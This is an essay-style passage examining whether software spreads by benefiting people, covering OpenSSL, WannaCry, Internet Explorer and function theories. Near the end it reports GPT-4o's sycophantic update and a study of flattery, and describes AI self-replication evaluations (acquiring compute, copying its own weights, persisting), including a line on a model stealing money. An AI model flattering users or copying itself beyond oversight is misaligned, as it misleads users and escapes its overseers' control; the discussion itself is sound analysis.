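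Income per copy matters as much as the number of copies. At 5 cents a copy, the program would need 120,000 copies to break even. If the copies bring in nothing, it can't break even, however many users it has or however much it helps them.

### OpenSSL and other neglected programs

OpenSSL came close to that last case. It is a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and by 2014 a large share of the world's web servers relied on it. That April, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed a serious flaw in it, later known as Heartbleed.

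The flaw was in a feature that lets two computers check that they are still connected. One sends a short "heartbeat" message and states how long it is, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte and claim it was about 64,000 bytes long, and the server would return that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. Neither the contributor who wrote the code nor the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it had noticed the mistake. It had been in the released versions for two years.

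Steve Marquess, who managed the money for the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote soon afterwards that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation also earned money from contracts, but only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Most people who used a bank's website had never heard of the library. The companies that had heard of it could use it for free, and each could hope that somebody else was checking the code.

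The first two steps of Lee's loop therefore worked very well, but the third hardly existed. OpenSSL also didn't lose users as the program in the model does when maintenance lapses. Users had no reason to leave over a flaw they didn't know about, so the library kept spreading with the flaw in it.

Within weeks, a group of large technology companies had pledged several million dollars through the Linux Foundation, some of it to pay two full-time developers for OpenSSL. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system copied the code and started a cleaned-up version called LibreSSL, and Google made its own, BoringSSL. Lee could fairly reply that benefit did secure upkeep in the end, since nobody would have paid to rescue a useless library. But OpenSSL had been useful since the late 1990s, and people with money noticed how much they depended on it only in April 2014.

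On the podcast, Lee compares our dependence on computers with our dependence on our gut bacteria, and says that switching off all the computers would cause mass starvation. He is probably right that we depend on computers. But a company can easily rely on a free software library without supporting it, whereas people can hardly avoid feeding their gut bacteria, which live on what they eat.

The problem has continued since Heartbleed. In 2024, researchers from Harvard and the Linux Foundation published a census of the free software that companies use most. Among roughly 50 of the leading projects outside npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, one developer made more than 80 percent of the changes in 17 percent of projects, and one or two developers did so in 40 percent. The same year, the company Tidelift surveyed more than 400 maintainers and found that 60 percent were not paid for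 the work.

These figures show that the upkeep is fragile, not that it is poor. One careful person can maintain a small package well, and a routine that adds spaces to the left of a word may need no more fixes. Courtney Miller and colleagues looked at neglect more directly in a 2025 study of npm, which found that about 15 percent of its widely used packages became abandoned over six years. Most projects that relied on an abandoned package kept using it, although projects removed it sooner if its maintainers had announced that they were stopping.

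Denis Pushkarev's core-js shows how little a maintainer may be able to do to get support from users. The package lets older browsers run newer JavaScript, and many popular websites include it. Pushkarev once made the installer print a message that asked for donations and mentioned that he was looking for a job, and many developers complained. In 2023 he wrote that his income from the project had fallen to about $400 a month. Hotmail's users had put up with a line of advertising that brought in new users, whereas Pushkarev's message asked people who already had what they wanted to support the package's upkeep.

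Usefulness explains quite well why people adopted and kept using OpenSSL and core-js. It explains much less about whether anyone maintained the code, which depended on whether the people who benefited knew about it and had a reason to pay.

### Seedless grapes

Farmers have for thousands of years supported other species because they are useful. In the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished two ways this changes a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to produce a particular result. In unconscious selection, people breed from the best animals they can get, with no thought of altering the breed. Darwin's example of unconscious selection was two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners had both bred from the same original stock for over fifty years. Neither owner wanted to change the sheep, yet the flocks came to look like different varieties.

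Lee suggests in the Viewpoint that teenagers may have shaped Snapchat more than its engineers did. This sounds like unconscious selection, because the teenagers kept the apps they enjoyed and deleted the others, without planning anybody's next version. But the owner of a flock both chose the sheep and bred from them, while teenagers only choose. Developers supply the variation, and they have to look at the figures, guess why people stayed, and decide what to build next. Users' choices therefore affect later versions mostly through developers' interpretation of them.

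Plants that people grow from cuttings make a closer comparison. In *Seedless Grapes*, Sperber (2007) says that domesticated species have "biological, cultural, and artifactual functions" at once. The biological function of a fruit is normally to get animals to eat it and scatter its seeds. A seedless grape has the cultural function of pleasing people, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Sperber thinks it still serves its biological function too, because it attracts people, who eat it and then spread the vine by other means.

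To propagate a seedless vine, a grower cuts off a piece, dips it in hormone to make it grow roots, and puts it in the ground. As Science World explains, the new plant is a clone of its parent, and without knowledgeable growers seedless plants could soon disappear. A wild vine with no seeds would probably leave few descendants or none, but the cultivated one has an enormous number of copies, partly because its lack of seeds makes it useful to the people who propagate it.

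This closely resembles Lee's picture of software. The vine and the program both need people to copy them, and people do so because they benefit from the copies. On the selected-effects theory, pleasing people is therefore a real function of the grape, in the same sense that sorting is a function of Timsort.

The comparison is incomplete because a vine has a life apart from the usefulness that got it copied. It takes in water, makes sugar and heals over a cut. If the grower moves away, it can live on in the hedge for decades, and it can do well or badly there whether or not anybody wants grapes. Being useful to people can also help an animal propagate at its own expense, as the somersault does for the male redback. There are more than 20 billion chickens because people like to eat them, and farmers have bred the meat varieties to grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

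Sperber instead thinks "artefact" is not a useful term for a theory, because biological and cultural functions merge in domesticated species. If he is right, Dennett can't deny functions to software just because people made it. Dennett can still distinguish the vine from the program, because that contrast depends on whether something is alive, not on who designed it.

### What a browser is for, and for whom

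The publisher's summary of Lee's second book, on the New Books Network, includes the question of whether a human is "a computer's way of making another computer". This adapts an old joke, dating back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler, that a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg. The cycle of hens and eggs has no natural starting point, so either can be seen as the means of producing the other. The same is true of Lee's loop, in which programs help people and people copy programs. To decide whose purpose a program serves, we need a theory of what gives an artefact its function.

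A web browser makes a good test, partly because of the text it sends to identify itself when it requests a page. In nearly every modern browser, this text begins with "Mozilla", a nickname for Netscape's browser in the 1990s. Netscape could display features that other browsers couldn't, so some websites sent their full pages only to browsers that sent this word. When Microsoft's browser could display the same features, its developers added the word too, and later developers copied them. Browsers still send it, long after Netscape disappeared.

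Neander defended the selected-effects theory for hearts, but the encyclopedia explains that she treated artefacts differently. If a designer selects something for an effect she hopes it will have, that effect is its function, with no history needed. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first browser in 1990 to help physicists share documents, so that was its function. The makers of today's browsers also intend people to bank and watch films with them. This designer-based account works well for new inventions, including those that fail.

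The intention-based theory of function works less well when intentions are easy to form. On Neander's account, a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the shoe the function of a hammer. Likewise, someone who opens a blank white page to light up a dark room gives the browser the function of a lamp. The theory then needs a further reason to say that displaying pages is what a browser is *really* for. It also needs a way to choose among the intentions of hundreds of programmers and the company that employs them.

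On Millikan's theory, a browser's functions are the effects that got earlier browsers copied, such as displaying pages. Eaton (2020) defends this approach in *Artifacts and Their Functions* and rejects both the maker's intention and current use as the source of function. The approach explains the word "Mozilla" well. The word is there because it got earlier browsers the full page, even if the programmer who copied it last year had never heard of Netscape.

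Beth Preston argues that people's intentions are products of the things around them. Plates have the function of holding food because people reproduced them for that, but people only form the intention to make a plate where plates already exist. She sees no point in asking whether the purpose or the function came first. Lee says much the same when he claims that earlier software shapes a programmer's purposes. Preston's version is more careful because it doesn't require software to have its own drive.

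She also thinks we can't simply apply biological terms to culture. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that "fitness" has no cultural counterpart, and that philosophers should look at how people actually reproduce and use things. Software partly supports her view, since a program can have a billion installed copies and no modified descendants. But her approach has trouble with the first browser, which had no ancestors of its own kind. If it had never managed to display a page, its history would have given it no function.

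Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from the plan that a designer passes on to users, which might be to type an address, press a key and read the page. A capacity of the browser is a function if it has a special place in such a plan and there is good reason to think the plan will work, given how the browser is built. Lighting a room is therefore at most a marginal function, because nobody teaches that plan to new users. But the word "Mozilla" has no place in an ordinary user's plan either. On this theory, it has a function only if the plans of the people who build browsers and websites are included.

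The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, working with Corey Maley and Justin Garson, proposed that functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms, an idea he restates in *Teleological Functions* (The Brains Blog, 2021). In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* (The Brains Blog), Maley and Piccinini apply it to both living things and artefacts, and take survival and inclusive fitness as the standard goals. In his later chapter *Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini also counts any other goal that an organism pursues, such as watching a film. On this view, a browser has the function of displaying pages because this regularly helps people do what they want.

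Unlike the others, this theory explains how much a part should do. Elselijn Kingma pointed out that a full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running or because its owner has taken poison. The stomach contributes nothing in either case, but only the second is a malfunction. Piccinini answers that the runner's body has sent the blood to the legs, where it is needed more urgently. Browsers similarly slow down pages in hidden tabs to give the visible page more processor time. If a bug slowed those pages down instead, the browser would be malfunctioning, even though the pages would behave the same way.

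| Theory | Source of a browser's functions | What the word "Mozilla" is for |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | What its makers want it to do | Getting full pages, if that is why they put it in |
| History of reproduction | What earlier browsers did that got them copied | Getting full pages, or whatever has kept it there recently |
| Use | The plan that designers pass on to users | Nothing, as far as ordinary users are concerned |
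| Contribution to goals | What it regularly does for people's goals | Getting pages to work, if any sites still check for it |

The goal-contribution theory best fits Lee's claim about benefit, but it reverses his argument. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini agree that buyers in a market select products roughly as nature selects organisms, so that some companies keep making copies and others close. But they think people select a product *because* it already has a function, so propagation results from having a purpose and doesn't create one. The accounting program that nobody ever copied therefore has a function, and so did OpenSSL throughout the years when hardly anyone paid for it.

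In their article, Dong and Piccinini reply to Fabian Hundertmark and two colleagues, who asked what would happen to the function of lungs if a pandemic stopped most of them from working. They answer that a function is what a part does when it does contribute to an organism's goals, so lungs would still be for supplying oxygen. Similarly, a faulty update that broke every copy of a browser overnight wouldn't change what the browser was for. Hundertmark responded that if no part of a kind has to do the job, then a womb might have the function of releasing eggs, since that would be helpful. Likewise, it would help users if their browsers corrected false statements on web pages, but this isn't a function that browsers are failing to perform. The theory needs to require that some browsers can do something, or at least once could, before it counts as a function of browsers.

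None of the four theories gives the browser a purpose of its own in the sense that matters to Dennett. Three of them refer directly to what people want or do. The fourth, based on the history of reproduction, doesn't have to, because it defines a thing's function only by which of its effects got it copied. It therefore comes closest to giving software a function that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but it doesn't give software an interest.

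The theories also differ on which people count. Suppose a browser records the pages people visit so that its maker can sell advertising. The designers intend this, and if the income pays for new versions, the recording helps the browser to propagate. Recording is therefore one of the browser's functions on the first two theories. But Dong and Piccinini usually speak of an artefact's contribution to its *users'* goals, and many users would rather not be recorded. Their theory could also count the goals of the company's staff and shareholders, since they are organisms too, but then a program could have a function that makes all its users worse off.

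## Software that spreads without benefiting its users

Some programs have spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners never wanted them, and others have kept their users long after something better came along. Benefit to users therefore doesn't explain all propagation. If it did, harmful software would die out. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, Lee says only that harmful software is likely to die out, which leaves room for a few exceptions.

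### Mutualists, commensals and parasites

Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close and lasting association between species, and distinguish three kinds by their effect on the host. A mutualist increases the fitness of both partners, a commensal has no effect on its host, and a parasite reduces its host's fitness.

In an essay on cultural evolution published by Edge, Dennett applies these terms to memes and expects to find all three kinds. He treats the kinds as regions of a continuum, because no practical test could show exactly where a benefit shrinks to nothing or turns into harm.

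Lee tends to use "symbiosis" as if it meant mutualism. When Dennett called deep learning "parasitic", Lee answered that it was symbiotic, but parasitism is a form of symbiosis. Dennett's word was also a poor choice by his own definition, because a translation program isn't a parasite if it leaves people better off, even if it depends entirely on human understanding.

For software, it makes more sense to ask whether people are better off with a program than without it, since its effect on how many children they have is rarely of interest. By this test, a spell checker is a mutualist, at least if we count being copied as a benefit to it. A preinstalled phone app that the owner never opens is roughly a commensal, and a program that locks people's files for ransom is a parasite.

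Since memes can spread without benefiting the people who carry them, Dennett thinks those people may fail to notice a meme, not care about it, or be "positively dead set against" it. He says people put up with harmful memes because they would have to give up too much to get rid of them. The ability to learn from others brings bad ideas along with good ones, and nobody would give it up to avoid the bad ones. Similarly, a hospital could protect itself from most malicious software by disconnecting every computer, but it would also lose its test results and appointment lists.

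Boudry (2018) notes in *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers* that the idea of cultural parasites has excited enthusiasts and annoyed critics. The critics are annoyed partly because people disagree about which ideas are harmful, and those who hold an idea usually think it is good for them. Malicious software is a clearer case, since hardly anyone whose computer carries it would defend it.

### Lee's illness reply

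On the FUTURES Podcast, Lee describes the harms done by software as "illnesses in a symbiotic relationship". His examples include social media's effects on culture and WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017. He prefers this picture to the common one of a war against an alien species. In his piece for Rorotoko, published early in the coronavirus pandemic, he also describes the virus as an illness to treat rather than an invasion to repel.

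If every program that spreads while harming people counts as an illness, no harmful program could be evidence against the claim that software spreads by benefiting people. Doctors can recognise pneumonia from its effects on the lungs, whatever they believe about how germs spread. Lee would need a similarly independent way to recognise a healthy relationship between people and software.

The description also fits some harms better than others. When antibiotics upset the balance of a person's gut bacteria, a useful partnership has gone wrong. OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw was similar, because the library was valuable both before and after it. WannaCry was more like a tapeworm, since it was never useful to the people whose computers it ran on.

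Lee does, however, predict that harmful variants will disappear and the symbiosis will grow stronger, which could turn out to be false. He argues that a parasite that destroys a host it depends on is likely to die out. People also fight back, as they did against WannaCry by giving computers what he calls "antibodies".

### Two worms

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network without anyone choosing to install it. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first to spread widely on 2 November 1988. According to the appeals court that later upheld his conviction, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, within a day or so. This is little better than a guess, because nobody knew exactly how many computers were on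 the internet.

Morris didn't mean the worm to slow these machines down. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but he worried that administrators would make their machines falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would try to enter the same computer. If 70 tried in an evening, the computer would end up with about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed to a halt.

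The WannaCry worm appeared on 12 May 2017. It used a method of entry stolen from an intelligence agency, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded $300 to restore them. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm infected 34 of these trusts, and many of the others shut down systems as a precaution. Officials estimated that hospitals cancelled over 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

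The outbreak slowed that evening, when security researchers registered a web address they had found in the worm's code. Each copy checked whether the address was active and stopped if it was. The researchers had registered it as a routine step, without knowing it would work as an off switch.

Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw, an antibody in Lee's terms, two months before the attack. The health service's technology body had sent out urgent warnings in March and April, but it could not force hospitals to act on them. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Large organisations often postpone updates, leaving such flaws open, because an update may stop another program from working.

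Lee's comparison with illness is most useful here. He argues that regulation should cover how people use technology as well as how companies design it. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw by May 2017, so a rule aimed only at Microsoft would have done little. A rule requiring hospitals to install urgent fixes might have prevented most of the damage.

### What happened to WannaCry afterwards

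*WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's report for the security company Sophos, examined what was left of the outbreak. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos software blocked 5.1 million attempts by infected computers to pass the worm on. These involved 12,481 different versions of the file. The original accounted for only 40 of the attempts, while ten versions accounted for two-thirds. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 versions, including most of the common ones. All of them could get past the off switch, and a damaged component in each left them unable to encrypt anything.

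The worm was still spreading the following year. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* reports more than 4.3 million blocked attempts in August 2019 alone, although Mackenzie warns that such totals also depend on the number of customers. The worm had not disappeared by 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) attributes 7.14 percent of the 71,860 users Kaspersky protected from ransomware that quarter to WannaCry, or about 5,100 users, more than for any other family it lists by name. These figures cover only Kaspersky's customers and don't separate working copies from broken ones.

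Lee's prediction is therefore half right. The destructive version of WannaCry almost stopped spreading, and much less damaging versions replaced it. But the worm's relationship with people became something close to commensalism rather than mutualism, and it still uses other people's computers and networks.

A little arithmetic from the study of epidemics helps to explain this. If each infected computer infects *b* others a day and goes on doing so for *T* days, it causes

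*R* = *b* × *T*

new infections in total. The outbreak grows if *R* is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Suppose a destructive worm infects 8 computers a day from each machine, but the staff notice and remove it after one day. A quiet worm infects only 2 a day but goes unnoticed for 30 days. The quiet worm causes 60 infections from each machine and the destructive one only 8, so the quiet one does better in the long run. On the first day, though, the destructive worm spreads four times as fast, and a worm can do most of its harm in a day.

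This process can leave a parasite very harmful, because selection favours whatever amount of harm gives it the most descendants. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon replaced the original because their hosts lived longer and passed on more of the virus, but the most common strains still killed most infected rabbits.

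We can't be sure that being harmless helped later versions of WannaCry spread. Mackenzie thinks it did, because a worm that doesn't lock files attracts little attention. But every version he examined could also bypass the off switch, and that change alone would have given it a huge advantage over the original. To separate the two effects, he would have needed a version that bypassed the off switch and could still encrypt files, and he found none. The three most common versions all contain the same damaged component, so they may have inherited the damage from a common ancestor that spread for another reason.

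The broken versions even benefit their hosts slightly. WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy, so a broken copy protects a machine from a working one. Mackenzie calls this almost a vaccine but stresses that nobody should rely on it, since a computer that can catch the broken version is open to many worse things. This protection isn't why the broken versions spread, because it keeps the destructive version out but doesn't help the broken one reach the next computer. A program can therefore benefit its users slightly even when that benefit plays no part in its spread.

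### Keeping people who would be better off elsewhere

Worms are rare among the programs on most people's computers, so ordinary commercial software is a bigger problem for Lee's account. It can spread because of the company behind it, as Internet Explorer did when Microsoft bundled it with Windows, which is one of Lee's own examples. In his essay on Plato and the Nerd, he treats the "browser wars" of that time as predation, which he considers a normal part of evolution, but a predator doesn't win by benefiting anyone else.

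Netscape's browser, Navigator, was harmed most. According to the judge's 1999 findings in the American government's case against Microsoft, Navigator's share of use fell from over 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to 36 percent. By about 2002, Internet Explorer had around 95 percent.

These figures alone don't show that bundling was responsible, because Internet Explorer was free and had also improved a great deal. Comparing internet providers is more informative. Microsoft had given AOL, then the largest provider, a place on the Windows desktop. In return, AOL made Internet Explorer its standard browser and agreed to do very little to promote others. By August 1998, Internet Explorer accounted for nearly 90% of browsing by customers of AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, compared with about 30% among customers of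 providers that had no such arrangement. Both groups could get the same browser free, so its quality can't explain most of the difference. If AOL's customers were less experienced than others, that would only have made them more likely to keep whatever browser they received.

After beating its rival, Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and took five years to produce the next major version. Meanwhile, competitors such as Firefox offered tabs and better security, but many people kept using Internet Explorer. Economists call the effort or expense of changing products a switching cost. Suppose a better browser would save someone ten minutes a month, but she would need three hours to install it, learn it and move her bookmarks and passwords. She would have to use it for eighteen months to recover that time. If she looks only a year ahead, it is reasonable for her to keep the worse browser.

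Other people's choices can make switching browsers much harder still. Companies had built internal websites that worked only in Internet Explorer, and for years South Korean banks required security add-ons that ran in no other browser. A customer who preferred Firefox could do nothing about this on her own. In 2011 Microsoft itself began a campaign to persuade people to give up Internet Explorer 6, which still had about 12 percent of the world's browser use ten years after its release. The company stopped supporting nearly all versions of Internet Explorer as a separate program in 2022, but its newer browser, Edge, still has a mode that runs old sites as Internet Explorer did.

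Lee can correctly reply that Internet Explorer benefited its users, since a mediocre browser is far better than none. The browser was therefore a mutualist, not a parasite, and his claim that useless programs tend to fail still holds. But the example undermines the idea that benefit decides *which* useful program spreads. Navigator and Firefox would also have let people read web pages, so this benefit can't explain why nearly everyone had Internet Explorer instead.

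Google's browser, Chrome, spread partly because it was a better product, which gave people a reason to switch. According to the measurement company StatCounter, it overtook Internet Explorer in May 2012, and most people who used Chrome on Windows had installed it themselves. But Google was also in a position to make sure that people heard about it. Google advertised Chrome on the most visited page on the web, and the browser later came with most Android phones.

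### When users like what does them no good

In both replies to Dennett, Lee assumes that people reward software that helps them. But people can only reward what seems to help. Dennett's example is the sweet tooth. People like sugar because it was once a sign of nourishing food, and recipes that exploit this taste have spread even though they have probably damaged people's health.

OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In two posts, it explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that it thought this had weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check.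 Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead.

Users' approval affected both the model's training and the decision to release it, but it did not measure how much the model helped people. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported an experiment that shows how much approval and benefit can differ. Participants discussed personal conflicts with an AI that either flattered them or did not. Those it flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again.

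The later history of GPT-4o is harder to judge. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, and it did so on 13 February despite petitions and more protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that would be hundreds of thousands of people.

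Some of those users may have been right that the model was good for them. A lonely person who enjoys a conversation has benefited from it, and it would be arrogant to assume that everyone who misses a chatbot has been fooled. But several lawsuits alleged that the model's sycophancy had contributed to suicides, for which OpenAI has denied responsibility. The protests don't settle whether the model was helping or harming people, because they could have been just as attached to it in either case.

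Lee has an explanation for such cases, but it conflicts with his claim about benefit. On the podcast he says that getting people addicted is "a fantastically powerful way to spread", and compares it to gut bacteria that make their hosts crave the foods the bacteria need. If both addiction and benefit can spread software, we can't tell from a program's popularity which one made it spread. Lee would do better to say that software spreads by getting people to keep it, and that benefiting them is one way to do so.

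GPT-4o's users also had little control over it. They kept it available for another six months by protesting, but they couldn't copy it. The model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could send an update to hundreds of millions of people in a few days and withdraw it just as quickly.

### "With the help of humans"

Lee writes that software replicates "with the help of humans". This could mean that people decide to make the copies, as programmers do when they reuse a module, or that people provide what copying requires, such as computers, networks and electricity. A worm can have the second kind of help without the first. Nobody at an English hospital decided to copy WannaCry, but it could not have spread there without the hospital's computers and the staff who kept them running. Tierra's parasites likewise depended on their hosts' copying routines.

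A worm also needs people in order to change. WannaCry's file stays the same from one computer to the next, so it can't adapt by itself when somebody blocks its way in. Mackenzie concluded that the later versions came from people who had altered the finished program, probably not its original authors.

An AI model that can write code and operate a computer might need less help of both kinds. *RepliBench* (2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: acquiring money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's own files, getting the copy to run on another computer, and keeping it running there. It tests the skills involved with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions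 of the tasks.

In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent for the two best models. It cautioned that the tests took place in simplified environments and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to. More capable models have since appeared, so the percentages are out of date, but tests still differ from real conditions.

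If a model had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Completing all four would produce only one copy. As with worms, the copies would multiply only if each made more than one further copy, on average, before somebody found it and switched it off.

A model that could do all this would make Lee's phrase false in its stronger meaning, because no person would need to decide to copy it. People would still make the chips and generate the electricity. Benefit to users might become important again, because a model that rented its own computers would have to pay for them, whereas a worm runs on computers that other people have paid for. The model could steal the money, or it could earn it by doing work that people would pay for, as the programs in Miller and Drexler's proposed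 markets would have done.

### A worm's purpose and its author's

Of all widely circulated software, worms come closest to having propagation as a purpose. Timsort spread because it sorts quickly, and it contains no code for copying itself. Nearly every computer that has a worm's copying code has it because the same code, running on another computer, copied it there. On the selected-effects theory, copying is therefore that code's function. The worm is also goal-directed to some extent, since it searches for new computers and tries another when it fails to enter one.

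But somebody wrote each worm for a reason. Morris wanted to expose bad security. Dark Reading's *WannaCry Detections At An All-Time High* mentions that investigators later attributed WannaCry to the Lazarus group, which works for North Korea. The ransom demand suggests that the group wanted money. Someone who thinks software has only the purposes people give it can say that the copying served these aims and that the worms had no other purpose.

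One way to separate the worm's purpose from the author's is to look for a worm that keeps spreading after its author no longer wants it to. Within hours of its release, Morris's worm was spreading against his wishes. That night, he and a friend arranged for an anonymous message to be sent out with instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that few people received the message in time.

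This isn't enough to give the worm a purpose that Morris hadn't given it. A landmine that explodes forty years after a war, when nobody wants it to, is still only doing what its makers designed it to do. We need a part that is there *because* it helped the worm to spread, where the author's aim would have led us to expect something else.

The later versions of WannaCry come closer to this. They can't lock files, so they are useless to a criminal who wants ransom money. Yet they are the ones that spread, while the version that can lock files has nearly stopped. We can explain their success by what helps a worm get copied, but not by what would earn its authors money. They still carry the code for encrypting files, much as blind cave fish still have eyes inherited from ancestors that could see.

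Even here, a person's intention may have replaced the one that lapsed. Whoever removed the off switch probably wanted the worm to spread, though we don't know why. A clearer case would be a worm whose own copying errors produced a version that nobody had intended and that spread better than the rest. Ray's parasites in Tierra arose this way, but he had built Tierra to let programs survive such errors.

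Suppose such a worm appeared on the open internet and kept spreading for decades after its author died. Its copying code would have a function that no living person wanted it to have, and Lee could fairly say that the code was for spreading the worm. Having that function would not imply that the worm had interests, and the same is true of Tierra's parasites.
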